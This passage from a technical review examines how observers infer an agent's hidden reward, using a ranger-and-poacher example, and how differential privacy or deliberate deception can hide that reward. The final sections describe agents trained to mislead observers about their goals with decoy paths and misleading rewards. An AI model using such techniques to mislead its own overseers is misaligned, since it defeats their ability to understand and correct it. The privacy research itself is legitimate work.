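queries, where δ is the permitted probability of failure. If the dynamics can change from step to step, there is another factor of H. With 100 states, 4 actions, 50 steps, an error of 0.1 and a failure probability of 1 in 32, their exact lower bound comes to over 4 million queries. An observer who already knew the dynamics would need none. Trying every action in every state equally often is as good as any other method, up to logarithmic factors.

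Recovering the whole set of rewards that make the agent's policy optimal, even in the worst case, is harder than finding one such reward. *On the Correctness and Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Komanduru and Honorio, 2019) gives a method for finding one with on the order of n² log(nk) samples, for n states and k actions. *A Lower Bound for the Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2021) shows that an observer who estimates the dynamics from trajectories needs at least on the order of n log n samples.

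Small errors in the assumed dynamics are not always serious. Skalse and Abate's worst case relies on rewards that grow as the error shrinks. Metelli and colleagues prove that if rewards must stay between −1 and 1, and can depend on the action and the time step, a small error only slightly changes the set of rewards that fit the agent's behavior.

That guarantee fails if the observer assumes that the reward depends only on where the agent is, as many IRL methods do. Suppose the ranger can take two trails, each of which ends at either a waterhole or a cliff. The first trail reaches the waterhole 51% of the time and the second 50%. A ranger who always takes the first trail must value the waterhole at least as much as the cliff. A poacher who thinks the first trail reaches the waterhole only 49% of the time will infer that the ranger values the cliff at least as much as the waterhole. If the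 reward could also depend on the trail, the poacher could also explain the choice by a slight preference for the first trail.

Few observers have a simulator that can start from any state. Lindner and colleagues study an observer who must explore the environment to learn about it and sees what the expert would do in each state visited. Their algorithm, AceIRL, directs exploration towards the states where more data would most reduce uncertainty about which policies are best. Its worst-case guarantee is of the same order as the one they give for an observer with a simulator.

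The next table shows how many samples the observer needed in the experiments. The target was a policy that fell short of the best one by less than 40% of the gap between the best and worst policies.

| Environment | Simulator, uniform sampling | AceIRL | Random exploration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Paths (based on the junction) | 1,900 | 10,780 | 17,840 |
| Double Chain | 1,980 | 11,580 | 23,640 |
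| Chain | 78 | 142 | 161 |
| Gridworld | 43 | 48 | 45 |

Having to explore made little difference in the small grid, but it multiplied the effort required by nearly six where the interesting states were at the end of long chains. A poacher who can walk the park's tracks can explore, but rangers won't tell the poacher what they would do in places they never visit.

### Seeing states without actions

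A GPS log records a driver's positions but not decisions, though an observer can often infer the driver's turns from successive positions. This inference is less reliable when actions can fail. Suppose a ranger at site X sets out for site Y on 45% of days, but floods turn the ranger back on one in five of those trips. A poacher who only checks which site the ranger is at each day sees a move on 36% of days. If the poacher also knows how often floods turn the ranger back, they can divide 36% by 0.8 to recover the 45%.

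In general, the observer sees how often each state follows another and has to solve

$$P(s'\mid s)=\sum_a \pi(a\mid s)\,P(s'\mid s,a)$$

for the policy π. There is a single solution if the actions' next-state distributions are linearly independent. In our simplified network, they aren't. Waiting and defending both leave a normal machine normal, so an attacker who sees only states can't tell whether the controller is defending it, and learns nothing about what a defence costs.

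Even when a solution exists, the poacher needs more data to find it. With the flooded road, the poacher needs about 45% more days than someone who sees the ranger set out. If only one attempt in ten succeeded, the poacher would need about 17 times as many.

Not being able to see the agent's actions is a much bigger problem when the observer also doesn't know the dynamics. Suppose a poacher sees only a ranger's location each day. A ranger who tries to move on 45% of days and succeeds four times in five looks the same as one who tries on 36% of days and always succeeds. At temperature 1, a poacher who mistakes the first ranger for the second underestimates the appeal of moving by 0.37.

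### How many days the poacher needs

Suppose the poacher has none of these problems and sees every visit by the original ranger, who chooses each day among sites worth 3, 2 and 0. How long does the poacher take to learn that A is better than B?

Let a and b be the daily probabilities of visits to A and B. Each day, A's lead over B in the poacher's count grows by 1 with probability a and shrinks by 1 with probability b. The lead therefore changes by a − b on average, with variance a + b − (a − b)². After n days, its average is n(a − b) and its standard deviation is the square root of n times that variance. The average lead reaches two standard deviations when

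$$n=\frac{4\left[a+b-(a-b)^2\right]}{(a-b)^2}.$$

At temperature 1, a is 0.705 and b is 0.259. The daily variance is 0.766 and the squared difference between a and b is 0.199, so n is 4 × 0.766/0.199, or about 16 days. At temperature 5, a is 0.422 and b is 0.346. The variance is almost the same, at 0.762, but the squared difference is only 0.0059, so n is about 520 days. By then, the poacher has about a 98% chance of seeing A ahead.

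The last column below shows how long a poacher who knows the temperature needs to estimate the gap between B and C to within 0.5, again at two standard errors. The estimate is the temperature times the logarithm of the ratio of visits.

| Temperature | Ranger's average reward per day | Days to tell A from B | Days to measure the gap between B and C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.87 | 3 | 1,870 |
| 1 | 2.64 | 16 | 520 |
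| 5 | 1.96 | 520 | 2,880 |
| 10 | 1.82 | 2,220 | 10,400 |

Compared with always going to A, the ranger loses 0.36 points a day at temperature 1 and 1.04 at temperature 5. The extra loss of 0.68 a day makes the poacher take more than 30 times as long to find the best site. At temperature 10, the ranger loses only another 0.14 a day, and the poacher's wait roughly quadruples again. At high temperatures, the wait grows roughly with the square of the temperature, while the ranger's loss can never exceed 1.33 a day, so a ranger who already adds a lot of noise can delay the poacher much longer for little extra loss. But the poacher still finds the best site eventually, and at temperature 5 the ranger has lost about 540 points by then.

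Some things are easier for the poacher to learn from a less precise ranger. At temperature 0.5, where the ranger is most precise, the poacher finds the best site in three days but needs more than five years to measure the gap between B and C, because the ranger goes to C only about once in 459 days.

### General rates

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove a similar result for much larger problems. They study maximum-entropy IRL when the reward is a weighted sum of known features. Once the number of independent trajectories, n, is large enough, the squared error in the weights falls in proportion to 1/n. So does the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the agent's behaviour and the behaviour the observer predicts, if the agent is soft-optimal for some such reward. Earlier guarantees for comparable measures of error fell only as 1/√n.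 Under the new guarantee, halving such an error takes twice as many trajectories instead of four times as many.

The theorem assumes that the observer knows the temperature and can compute the soft-optimal policy for any weights, which requires access to the environment. It also assumes that every change in the weights changes the behaviour, which rules out the ambiguity from potential shaping. If no weights reproduce the agent's behaviour exactly, the estimate still approaches the best-fitting weights at the same rate.

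When the dynamics are deterministic and the model is right, the expected divergence is about d/(2n). The ranger's rewards have two unknown differences, so the divergence is about 1/n, or 0.01 after 100 days. Raising the temperature makes the reward harder to estimate, but the formula doesn't depend on temperature, so the poacher learns the frequencies of the ranger's visits equally fast at any temperature.

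This is possible because Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour scale each error in the reward by how much it affects behaviour. An error about C matters little when the ranger rarely goes there. They also prove that no method can improve on the 1/n rate for the weights in the deterministic case.

The observer needs much more data without a list of features. Belomestny, Naumov and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning*, consider an observer who sees one long run of N steps and assumes only that the Q-values vary smoothly with the state. If the state has d dimensions and the Q-values have about β derivatives, the squared error falls roughly as

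$$\left(\frac{\tau^{2}\,|A|\,t_{\text{mix}}}{N}\right)^{2\beta/(2\beta+d)}.$$

Here τ is the temperature, |A| is the number of actions, and t_mix is the number of steps before the agent's position is nearly independent of where it started. A slow-moving agent reveals less per step because consecutive observations are similar. With two derivatives, the observer has to watch 2.8 times as long to halve the squared error in two dimensions, and 16 times as long in 12 dimensions. Belomestny and colleagues prove that no method can improve on the exponent. The observer still recovers only one of the shaped versions of the reward, chosen by a least-squares rule.

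An observer who can choose the environments in which the expert acts needs fewer trajectories. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, choosing environments well cut the worst loss in 1,000 new environments by half to five sixths, compared with watching the expert in a single environment.

### When part of one path is enough

A poacher who already knows that the ranger is heading for one of two sites doesn't need to estimate any rewards. Researchers call this problem *goal recognition*. *Deceptive Reinforcement Learning for Privacy-Preserving Planning* builds on a method by Ramirez and Geffner, who ask how much the observed actions would cost an agent with each possible goal. For each goal G, let Δ be the cost of the cheapest plan that includes the observed actions O, minus the cost of the cheapest plan that doesn't. Then

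$$P(O\mid G)=\frac{1}{1+\exp(\alpha\,\Delta_G)},\qquad P(G\mid O)\propto P(O\mid G)\,P(G),$$

where α is the observer's confidence that the agent chooses cheap plans.

Suppose the park is a grid of trails, and each step carries a penalty of 1. Site A is four steps north and two west of the ranger's station, and site B is four north and two east. The shortest route to either takes six steps. The poacher considers the two sites equally likely and sets α to 1.

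| Steps seen | Extra cost if going to A | Extra cost if going to B | Probability of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| North | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| North, west | 0 | 2 | 81% |
| North, west, west | 0 | 4 | 97% |

After the first two steps, a ranger going to A can still finish in six steps, but one going to B needs eight. P(O|G) is 0.5 for A and 1/(1 + e²) ≈ 0.12 for B, which makes A 81% likely. If the poacher knew that the ranger always took a shortest route, the single step west would rule out B.

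*Deceptive Reinforcement Learning for Privacy-Preserving Planning* extends the method to any list of candidate rewards. For each candidate, the observer adds up how far the Q-value of each observed action falls short of the best available, and takes the exponential of the total. In this example, that gives 88% for A after two steps and 98% after three. The observer needs Q-values for every candidate, which requires either the dynamics or a way to train an agent on each candidate reward. With those Q-values, the poacher learns more from three steps than from two weeks of counting visits at temperature 1.

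### The last deceptive point

The ranger in the table revealed the destination early by turning west on the second step. Going north four times and then west twice also takes six steps, but keeps both sites equally likely until the fifth. Masters and Sardina use the term *last deceptive point* for the last point on a path at which the true goal is not yet more likely than every other goal. On this route, that point is two steps from A. For a ranger who starts by going west, it is the station itself, six steps from A. Going north first therefore hides the destination for four more steps than starting west, without making the trip longer.

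A detour can't hide the destination once the ranger is less than two steps from A. The two sites are equally far from the station, so whatever route the ranger takes, the poacher will think A more likely whenever the ranger is closer to A than to B. The sites are four steps apart, so any point less than two steps from A is more than two steps from B. Masters and Sardina show that every goal has a radius like this, inside which the agent gains nothing from further deception and should go straight to the goal.

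This reasoning assumes a naive observer, who believes the agent is only looking for an efficient route. But seeing more steps helps other observers too. Even the objectives of the deceptive agents in *Deceptive Reinforcement Learning for Privacy-Preserving Planning* became easier to infer the longer the agents acted.

### How long an environment can keep a secret

*Goal Recognition Design* (Keren, Gal and Karpas, 2014) defines a measure of the whole environment, *worst-case distinctiveness*, whereas the last deceptive point describes a single path. Worst-case distinctiveness is the largest number of steps an agent can take along an optimal route to its goal while the same steps could still begin an optimal route to another goal. On the poacher's map it is four, because optimal routes to A contain only steps north and west and those to B only steps north and east, so they can share only the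 four steps north. It would be zero if A were due west of the station and B due east.

Keren and colleagues aim to redesign environments so that agents reveal their goals sooner, for example by removing some available actions. Suppose the poacher fells a tree across the first stretch of trail north of the station. The ranger can still reach either site in six steps, but has to start by going west for A or east for B, so the worst-case distinctiveness falls from four to zero. A ranger who wanted privacy could instead close the trails that lead west and east from the station, which would force every trip to start north.

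### Predicting where taxis are going

Ziebart and colleagues' 2008 work on Pittsburgh taxis was an early test of this kind of inference on real journeys. Their formula for inferring a driver's destination makes essentially the same comparison as Ramirez and Geffner's, but it counts every possible route, weighted by how good it is, instead of only the best one.

Ziebart and colleagues' formula uses route preferences learned from other drivers, so a new driver gets little protection from having no record of past trips. Much more data for learning such preferences has become available since 2008. In *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps*, Barnes and colleagues (2023) applied IRL to road networks with hundreds of millions of states and improved route quality by 16–24%. They used the learned preferences to recommend routes, but an observer could use the same kind of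 model in the formula to guess destinations.

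## Adding noise during training

The ranger can also add noise to the values of the three sites before planning patrols. This makes premise (d) of the leak argument false, because the ranger then acts on a reward that differs from the true one. Most work on this defence aims for *differential privacy*, a guarantee that Cynthia Dwork and colleagues introduced in 2006 to protect individual records in databases.

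### What the guarantee says

A *mechanism* M is a procedure, usually with some randomness in it, that turns an input into an output. A training run that turns a reward function into a policy is one example. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two *neighbouring* inputs d and d′ and any set S of outputs,

$$\Pr[M(d)\in S]\;\le\;e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(d')\in S]+\delta.$$

ε is the *privacy budget*, and a smaller budget means stronger privacy. δ is a small allowance for outputs that break the limit. If δ is zero, no output can change the odds between two neighbouring rewards by more than a factor of e^ε. A poacher who starts out undecided between them can become at most 52% sure if ε is 0.1, 73% sure if it is 1, and 99.995% sure if it is 10.

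Differential privacy is preserved under *post-processing*, so anything computed from a private output without going back to the input is just as private. If a noisy reward is private, so are any policy computed from it and all the patrols that follow that policy. As Benvenuti, Hawkins and colleagues (2023) point out in *Differentially Private Reward Functions in Policy Synthesis for Markov Decision Processes*, the guarantee holds even against inference methods that nobody has invented yet.

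The guarantee weakens as inputs get further apart. *Reward-Driven Learning under Prompt-Level Differential Privacy* (Zhao, Januszewicz and Jung, 2026) gives a limit of e^{kε}, with a larger δ, for inputs k steps apart, where each step leads from one neighbour to the next. The guarantee also weakens with each additional release, because the budgets of separate releases add up.

### Which rewards are neighbours

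The privacy guarantee therefore depends on which rewards count as neighbours. *Privacy-preserving Q-Learning with Functional Noise in Continuous Spaces* (Wang and Hegde, 2019) defines neighbours more broadly than the other two papers in the table. The last column shows whether the ranger's true rewards and a version with A and B swapped are neighbours under each definition.

| Paper | Two reward functions are neighbours if | Are (3, 2, 0) and (2, 3, 0) neighbours? |
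|---|---|---|
| Wang and Hegde | No entry differs by more than 1 | Yes |
| Prakash and colleagues | Their L2 distance is at most 1 | No, the distance is 1.41 |
| Benvenuti and colleagues | Only one entry differs, by at most b | No, they are two steps apart if b = 1 |

The same ε can therefore mean quite different things in different papers.

### Noise on the reward itself

The simplest method adds a random number to each entry of the reward function and then plans as usual. Benvenuti and colleagues draw these numbers from a normal distribution with standard deviation

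$$\sigma=\frac{b}{2\varepsilon}\left(z+\sqrt{z^{2}+2\varepsilon}\right),$$

where z is the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability δ. With b = 1, ε = 1 and δ = 0.01, z is 2.33 and σ is 2.52.

Suppose the ranger adds noise of this size to the values 3, 2 and 0 once, and then always goes to the site with the highest noisy value. That site is A with probability 55%, B with 34% and C with 11%. A poacher who considers (3, 2, 0) and (2, 3, 0) equally likely, and sees the ranger go to A, becomes 61% sure that the values are (3, 2, 0). Watching more patrols gives the poacher no further information, because the ranger bases every patrol on the same noisy values.

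If the ranger drew new noise every morning, the average reward would still be 2.32 a day. But the poacher would see the ranger visit the three sites 55%, 34% and 11% of the time, and could tell A from B after about 81 days. Drawing the noise once gives much better protection, but leaves an 11% chance that the ranger will spend every day at the worthless site.

Benvenuti and colleagues designed their method for teams in which each agent sends its reward function to a central planner, which computes a joint policy. If each agent adds noise before sending, the noise scale σ stays at 2.52 regardless of team size. If the planner adds noise to the joint reward instead, σ reaches 66,174 for a team of ten, because one agent's reward affects the joint reward for every combination of the other agents' actions.

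### Noise inside the learning algorithm

Other methods add noise while the agent learns. In value iteration, which repeats the Bellman update until the values settle, Prakash and colleagues add it to every update:

$$V(s)\leftarrow\max_a\mathbb{E}\left[r(s,a)+\gamma V(s')\right]+\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2).$$

For neural networks, the noise usually goes into the gradient. An algorithm called DP-SGD computes a gradient for each training example, shrinks any that is longer than a fixed limit, sums them, and adds noise in proportion to the limit. As a result, no single example can have much influence on the network.

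Wang and Hegde explain why DP-SGD is poorly suited to protecting a secret reward function. DP-SGD assumes that neighbouring datasets differ in one example, whose effect is diluted among the others in its batch. Changing the whole reward function can change every reward the agent receives at once, so the effect is no longer diluted and the noise has to grow by a factor equal to the batch size.

Their own method adds noise to the Q-function. For each action, it draws a random curve over all the states, so that nearby states get similar noise, and adds the curve to the Q-values during training. An observer can then query the Q-function at any number of states without wearing down the guarantee. The required noise level is

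$$\sigma\ge\frac{C}{\varepsilon}\sqrt{2K\log\left(e+\varepsilon/\delta\right)},$$

where K is the number of updates and C depends on the learning rate, the batch size and how sharply the network's output can change. Four times as many updates need twice as much noise.

Adding noise only to the finished Q-function would avoid the factor K. But the effect of a change in the reward adds up over all future steps, so the noise would have to grow with 1/(1 − γ), which is 100 at a discount factor of 0.99. Wang and Hegde prefer to protect each small update. In their experiments on a small problem with ε = 0.45, their agents improved, while agents trained with DP-SGD or with noise on the reward did not improve at all.

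The guarantee covers any policy computed from the noisy Q-function. Many algorithms also use the raw rewards to adjust a separate policy, and the guarantee fails for them unless they add noise to that policy too.

### An attack on 24 frozen lakes

To test how well an IRL observer does in practice, Prakash and colleagues trained agents with eight private methods on 24 versions of FrozenLake, a game in which an agent crosses slippery ice to a goal. Half the grids were 5 × 5 and half 10 × 10. Some squares held holes, and others gave extra reward.

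| Learning algorithm | Where the noise enters | Versions |
|---|---|---|
| Value iteration | Every Bellman update | 1 |
| Deep Q-network (DQN), which learns Q-values with a neural network | Gradients | 3 |
| DQN | Q-function, by Wang and Hegde's method | 1 |
| Proximal policy optimization (PPO), which adjusts a policy network directly | Gradients of the policy network | 3 |

The researchers tested nine budgets: 0.1, 0.105, 0.2, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10 and infinity, which means no noise. Repeating each combination ten times took over 17,000 runs and three weeks. The attacker applied a linear program like Ng and Russell's to each trained policy. The researchers then compared the reconstructed reward with the true one, using the rescaled distances and sign counts described earlier.

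The distance between the reconstructed and true rewards did not depend on the privacy budget. This held for all eight methods, both grid sizes and every measure. Rewards reconstructed from DQN policies were furthest from the true rewards, followed by those from PPO and then value iteration, although most of the agents earned similar returns. Prakash and colleagues conclude that making the policy private does not make the reward private.

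### What a flat curve shows

The experiment is good evidence that an owner could not have controlled what this attacker recovered by changing the budget. It is much weaker evidence that the attacker recovered a lot, because an attack that always failed would also produce a flat curve.

For the neural-network methods, Prakash and colleagues list noise levels of 1 for a privacy budget of 10, 150 for a budget of 0.105, and 94,229 for a budget of 0.1, with gradients scaled so that one example's influence is at most 1. A policy trained with noise of 94,229 should be almost unrelated to the reward. If the attacker did as well against that policy as against one trained without noise, the attacker probably learned little from either. Reconstructing a reward from a random policy would have been a useful comparison.

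The results for value iteration look more like a leak. In pictures of four grids, the reconstructed rewards show a bar of obstacles, a rewarding path along the edge and the rewarding blocks inside a maze. They also show a worthless corner as valuable and are wrong in the middle of one grid, where the agent rarely had reason to go.

The researchers report fixing the random seed, which may have given every repeated run the same noise. In two examples with a budget of 0.5, the variance of the reconstructed rewards between runs was only about 10⁻¹⁹. One of these used value iteration with a listed noise level of 83, so fresh noise should have led to different policies.

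The distance measures are also a problem because they can be large even when nothing is hidden. The original and shaped rewards of the two-site ranger from earlier rank all policies identically, yet after rescaling, the L2 distance between them is 1.69 out of a possible 2. In FrozenLake the reward depends only on the square, which rules out most shaping, but adding a constant can still produce a large distance. The ranking of DQN, PPO and value iteration is therefore a poor guide to which of them leaks least. The curves are flat, so the differences between them presumably come from the learning algorithms and not from the privacy noise.

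### Does the noise match the stated budget?

The size of the noise depends on the *sensitivity*, the most that a quantity can change between neighbouring inputs. For value iteration, Prakash and colleagues use a sensitivity of 1.05. They derive a limit of n/(n − 1) for a grid with n squares, which is 25/24 for the smaller grids, and round it up. But they fail to reverse an inequality when dividing it by 1 − n, a negative number, so the result is not an upper limit.

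We can check the limit of 1.05 by adding a constant to the reward. On a 5 × 5 grid, adding 0.2 to every square gives a neighbouring reward function, because the L2 distance is √(25 × 0.2²) = 1. If the agents trained on these two reward functions start from the same values, one Bellman update makes their values differ by 0.2 on each square, which is also an L2 distance of 1. No other neighbouring reward function produces a larger difference in one update, because the value of a square changes by no more than its reward does. So 1.05 is a valid limit for one update.

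It is not valid for the final values. At a discount factor of 0.99, an extra 0.2 on every step adds up to 0.2/(1 − 0.99) = 20, so the final values differ by 20 on each square. The L2 distance is then 100, about 95 times the stated limit.

A correct limit for one update is enough if the budget accounts for all the updates. Prakash and colleagues assume that an observer may see every one, and they allow up to 10,000. Protecting 10,000 updates takes 100 times as much noise as protecting one. But their listed noise levels for value iteration match the formula

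$$\frac{2\log(1.25/\delta)\times1.05^{2}}{\varepsilon^{2}}$$

with δ = 10⁻⁴. This is the variance that the standard formula gives for a single release, although the paper labels the numbers as standard deviations. At ε = 1, the formula's standard deviation is 4.6 for one update and 456 for 10,000. The listed figure is 20.8.

The gradient-based methods have the problem that Wang and Hegde described. Standard accounting for DP-SGD measures the privacy of one training example, but the secret here is the whole reward function. The budgets in the experiment therefore probably overstate how much privacy the agents had. A correctly calibrated method might have produced a different curve, but it would have needed much more noise, and the agents might have learned nothing.

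### Small changes and large features

A correct guarantee may still not protect what the observer wants to know. Suppose the ranger's sites are worth 30, 20 and 0, and the ranger adds the same noise as before, with a standard deviation of 2.52. Site A still ranks above site B with probability 99.7%, so a poacher choosing between (30, 20, 0) and (20, 30, 0) needs only one patrol to reach odds of nearly 400 to 1. The guarantee still holds for neighbours, so the poacher can't tell 30 from 31. But the two candidates are 20 steps apart, which is too far for the guarantee to keep the poacher from being practically certain.

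More noise would hide the best site only by sending the ranger to the wrong one more often. Suppose the owner wants the ranger to have at least a 90% chance of going to the better of A and B. The chance of a visit to A is then at least 90% if A is better and at most 10% if B is better, so a single visit to A multiplies the odds that A is better by at least nine. This is true wherever the noise is added. A policy that earns well under very different rewards has to behave differently under each.

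Benvenuti and colleagues consider it an advantage that large features of the reward survive the noise. In one test, two agents must meet in the corner of a 4 × 4 grid, and every other combination of state and action earns −1. If meeting earns 5, a privacy budget of 0.1 reduces the agents' return by 108% on average. If it earns 50, the same budget reduces the return by only 1.5%, because the noise almost never changes which outcome is best. The researchers advise designers to choose rewards with such gaps so that "goal" and "avoid" states survive the noise. With a budget of 1.3 and the reward of 5, the agents' return falls by about 5%, which the researchers describe as a sign that privacy and performance are compatible. That is true if the secret is the exact reward values, but the gaps they recommend also help an observer who wants to know the goal.

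Noise can delay an observer even when it leaves the goal unchanged. In another simulation, a vehicle followed waypoints planned from a noisy reward, while an adversary tried to predict its target from its position, speed and acceleration. Without noise, the adversary identified the target when the vehicle was 101.5 km away from it. With a budget of 0.2, the vehicle got 54 km closer before the adversary identified the target, even though it switched off the noise at 80 km. However, the adversary assumed a ballistic path, and an observer who expected waypoints might have done better.

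*Differentially Private Contextual Linear Bandits* (Shariff and Sheffet, 2018) proves a related theorem about a learner that chooses an action for each of a series of users based on private facts about that user. If the actions themselves must be differentially private, regret grows linearly, so the average loss per user never shrinks to zero. The intuition, given in *Randomized algorithms for precise measurement of differentially-private, personalized recommendations* (2023), is that privacy forces the learner to keep a minimum probability on every action forever, including actions it has learned are bad for the current user.

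### Protecting one person's feedback

Differential privacy works much better when the secret is one person's contribution to the reward. Suppose the value of each site is the average of 1,000 visitors' reports, each between 0 and 10. One visitor can change one site's value by at most 0.01. With b = 0.01, the noise on the reward shrinks from 2.52 to about 0.025, which has practically no effect on the patrols. The poacher still learns that A is best, but very little about what any one visitor reported.

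A soft-optimal ranger gets this kind of protection without adding any noise to the reward. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025) point out in *KL-regularization Itself is Differentially Private in Bandits and RLHF* that the soft-optimal rule is a form of the *exponential mechanism*, a standard tool of differential privacy. If one person can change any value by at most Δ, a single choice at temperature τ has a privacy budget of ε = 2Δ/τ. At temperature 1, with 1,000 visitors, that is 0.02 per patrol. The poacher needs about 16 days to tell A from B, which brings the total budget to 0.32. By then the patrols have revealed the best site, but they have changed the odds on any visitor's report by a factor of at most 1.4.

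Recent work applies the same idea to language models. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict their preferences, and training steers the language model towards answers that score well. Cho and Sun (2026), in *Privacy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Decoupled Reward Modeling*, note that many private versions of RLHF protect only the preference, although the question can be just as sensitive. Their example is a 35-year-old software engineer with early-onset Parkinson's disease who asks about changing medication. They count two datasets as neighbours if they differ in one whole record, which includes the question, both answers and the preference.

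Cho and Sun add noise only when training the reward model. The privacy guarantee still holds for anything done with the reward model afterwards, a property called post-processing. Training the language model can therefore involve as many uses of the reward model as necessary without weakening the guarantee, and the reward model doesn't have to be kept secret. They prove that privacy adds a separate term to the usual error from limited data. On a public set of human preferences, their method did better than earlier private methods at every privacy budget they tried.

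In *Privacy Without Regret*, Jain, Bhattad and Chowdhury (2026) protect the same kind of data when the model is already in use. Their system generates several answers, adds Gumbel noise to each one's score and returns the answer with the highest total, which is equivalent to a soft-optimal choice among them. The noise can improve the result, because the highest score often belongs to an answer that the reward model has overrated. In one worked example, any privacy budget above about 0.8 per answer requires no more noise than good performance does. But this threshold depends on a quantity that the owner usually doesn't know, and the budgets for separate answers still add up.

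The secret can also be a training problem, such as an unpublished exam question. Zhao and colleagues trained a small language model on mathematics problems, using a public program to check its answers. The model made several attempts at each problem, and training favoured those that passed. Limiting each attempt's gradient separately would give problems with more attempts more influence, so the researchers added up the gradients from all the attempts at a problem and limited the total.

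With a privacy budget of 8, adding the reward signal improved accuracy by 2.65 percentage points on one mathematics test and 3.24 on another, compared with the same private training without the signal. These gains were 85–90% of those from training without privacy, but on a common-sense test the figure was only 45%. A budget of 8 is loose, since it allows the odds to change by a factor of almost 3,000, but tightening it to 1 lowered accuracy on the first mathematics test by at most another 1.2 points.

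In some applications, each user has a separate reward function. He (2026), in *Differentially Private Policy Optimization in Linear MDPs with Adversarial Rewards*, studies a learner that serves one user per episode. Neighbouring inputs differ in one user's entire record, including the reward function. The algorithm adds noise to averages over batches of users, and in the regret bound, the term due to privacy grows more slowly with the number of users than the main term. This is possible because He uses joint differential privacy, as Shariff and Sheffet do. It covers everything other people see, but not the actions the learner takes for the user whose data is being protected, because those must suit that user to be useful. *Towards Differentially Private Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation* (2026) extends such results to much more general learners.

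Joint privacy prevents a patient from using their own treatment to work out another patient's preferences. It gives no protection against someone who can also see the other patient's treatment. The 2023 paper on recommendations makes this point about platforms, which see what they recommend to each user. For the same reason, joint privacy doesn't hide a ranger's objective from a poacher who watches the patrols.

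## Behaving so as to mislead the observer

Premise (d) of the leak argument is that the agent does not alter its behaviour to hide its reward. A ranger who knows about the poacher can deliberately make this false. Suppose the ranger's sites A, B and C are worth 3, 2 and 0, and the ranger goes to A on 49% of days and to B on 51%. A poacher who trusts the visit counts will eventually conclude that B is the best site. The ranger earns 2.49 a day, while a soft-optimal ranger at temperature 5 earns only 1.96 and still reveals the best site after about 520 days.

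The studies in this section all concern owners who want to protect a reward from hostile outsiders, such as poachers, network intruders or enemy drones. Most of the studies tested their methods on observers who did not expect deception.

### Hiding the true and showing the false

The military strategists Bell and Whaley divided deception into *dissimulation*, or hiding the true, and *simulation*, or showing the false. Entropy-based randomisation is dissimulation, because it makes the real explanation harder to identify but doesn't suggest a false one. The ranger who visits B slightly more often than A is using simulation.

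On the earlier map of trails, a ranger bound for A, in the north-west, can go north first to hide the destination without making the trip longer. If the ranger goes north and then east, the poacher is led to expect B, in the north-east, but the trip to A takes eight steps instead of six.

### Misleading people about a destination

*Deceptive Reinforcement Learning for Privacy-Preserving Planning* tested two ways for an agent to hide its destination. An "ambiguous" agent prefers steps that keep several destinations plausible. An "irrational" agent mixes progress towards its goal with steps that make little sense for any destination. Both methods change the path, which misleads an observer who assumes the agent takes an efficient route.

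The researchers first used an algorithm that makes this assumption. At each point on a path, they subtracted the probability it gave to the true destination from the probability it gave to the most likely false one. They averaged these differences over the path, so a positive score means that, on average, the most likely false destination had a higher probability than the true one.

| Agent | Average score |
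|---|---|
| Honest | −0.24 |
| Ambiguous | −0.16 |
| Irrational, weaker setting | −0.13 |
| Irrational, stronger setting | −0.009 |

All the scores are negative, so even this naive algorithm usually favoured the true destination. The stronger irrational agent came close to a tie, but some of its paths were more than four times as long as the honest ones. The ambiguous agent took shorter paths, and its advantage over the honest agent was only just statistically significant (p = 0.04).

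The return lost by taking a longer path depends on the discount factor. In these experiments, the agent received a reward of 10,000 for reaching the destination and −1 for each ordinary step. If the shortest path takes 50 steps, a 200-step path reduces the return by only 1.5% without discounting, but by nearly four fifths at a discount factor of 0.99.

The researchers also recruited 69 people and told them that the agent might try to hide its destination. Each person saw 38 partly completed paths and estimated how likely each destination was. After a quarter of the path, their accuracy was close to chance. It improved as they saw more, but at the 75% mark they still rated a false destination above the true one, on average, for the deceptive agents, while the algorithm already ranked the true destination higher.

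People were less accurate than the algorithm even when the agent was honest. Early on, they tended to rate a false destination above the honest agent's true one, presumably because they suspected a trick. A warning about deception can therefore give an agent some privacy even when it acts honestly. The participants had little reason to try hard, which the researchers list as a limitation. They earned $4 for the whole task, much less than a poacher could gain from a correct guess.

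### Making worthless places look valuable

Chirra and colleagues designed Max Misinformation to mislead an observer who watches many runs. The owner sets a minimum true return, and the agent maximizes a misleading reward subject to that minimum. As a result, the agent makes many extra visits to places of little value. An observer who assumes that the agent visits places because they are valuable will overestimate their value.

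They compared two versions of this method with Wang and Hegde's noisy Q-function. The observer knew the agent's exact occupancy measure and used maximum causal entropy IRL. Each cell below gives the correlation between the recovered and true rewards, followed by their EPIC distance. We would expect a correlation of about 0 and a distance of about 0.71 for unrelated rewards.

| Problem | Noisy Q-function | Misleading, based on trajectories | Misleading, based on occupancy |
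|---|---|---|---|
| Random decision processes | 0.31, 0.58 | 0.30, 0.58 | 0.67, 0.39 |
| Four connected rooms | 0.09, 0.67 | 0.03, 0.69 | 0.22, 0.62 |
| Slippery ice | 0.11, 0.67 | 0.05, 0.72 | 0.34, 0.57 |

The trajectory version hid the reward slightly better than noise in the rooms and on the ice, and about equally well in the random problems. The occupancy version hid it less well than noise in every case. The clearer advantage of the misleading method is that the owner can choose the return in advance, whereas agents trained with the same amount of noise in the Q-function earned very different returns.

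The improvement over entropy-based randomisation was much larger. On a 5 × 5 ice grid, the correlation fell from 0.90 to between 0.17 and 0.46, depending on the version. In the random problems, it fell from 0.98 to between 0.43 and 0.77, so a lot of information still leaked. The trajectory version's correlation in the random problems was 0.58, almost twice its figure in the table above, which suggests the results depend heavily on the test conditions. An occupancy version did best in this comparison, and Chirra and colleagues don't recommend any one version over the others.

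If the trajectory version starts from a soft-optimal policy, its misleading reward is the true reward with its sign reversed, apart from scale and potential shaping. This is because a soft-optimal agent's log-probabilities equal its rewards, again apart from scale and shaping. In Chirra and colleagues' example, three places worth 1, 2 and 3 get misleading rewards of 4.15, 2.15 and 0.15, so each extra point of true reward lowers the misleading reward by 2. In theory, all policies that earn exactly the floor do equally well on such a reversed reward, so what the observer sees depends on which of them the algorithm returns.

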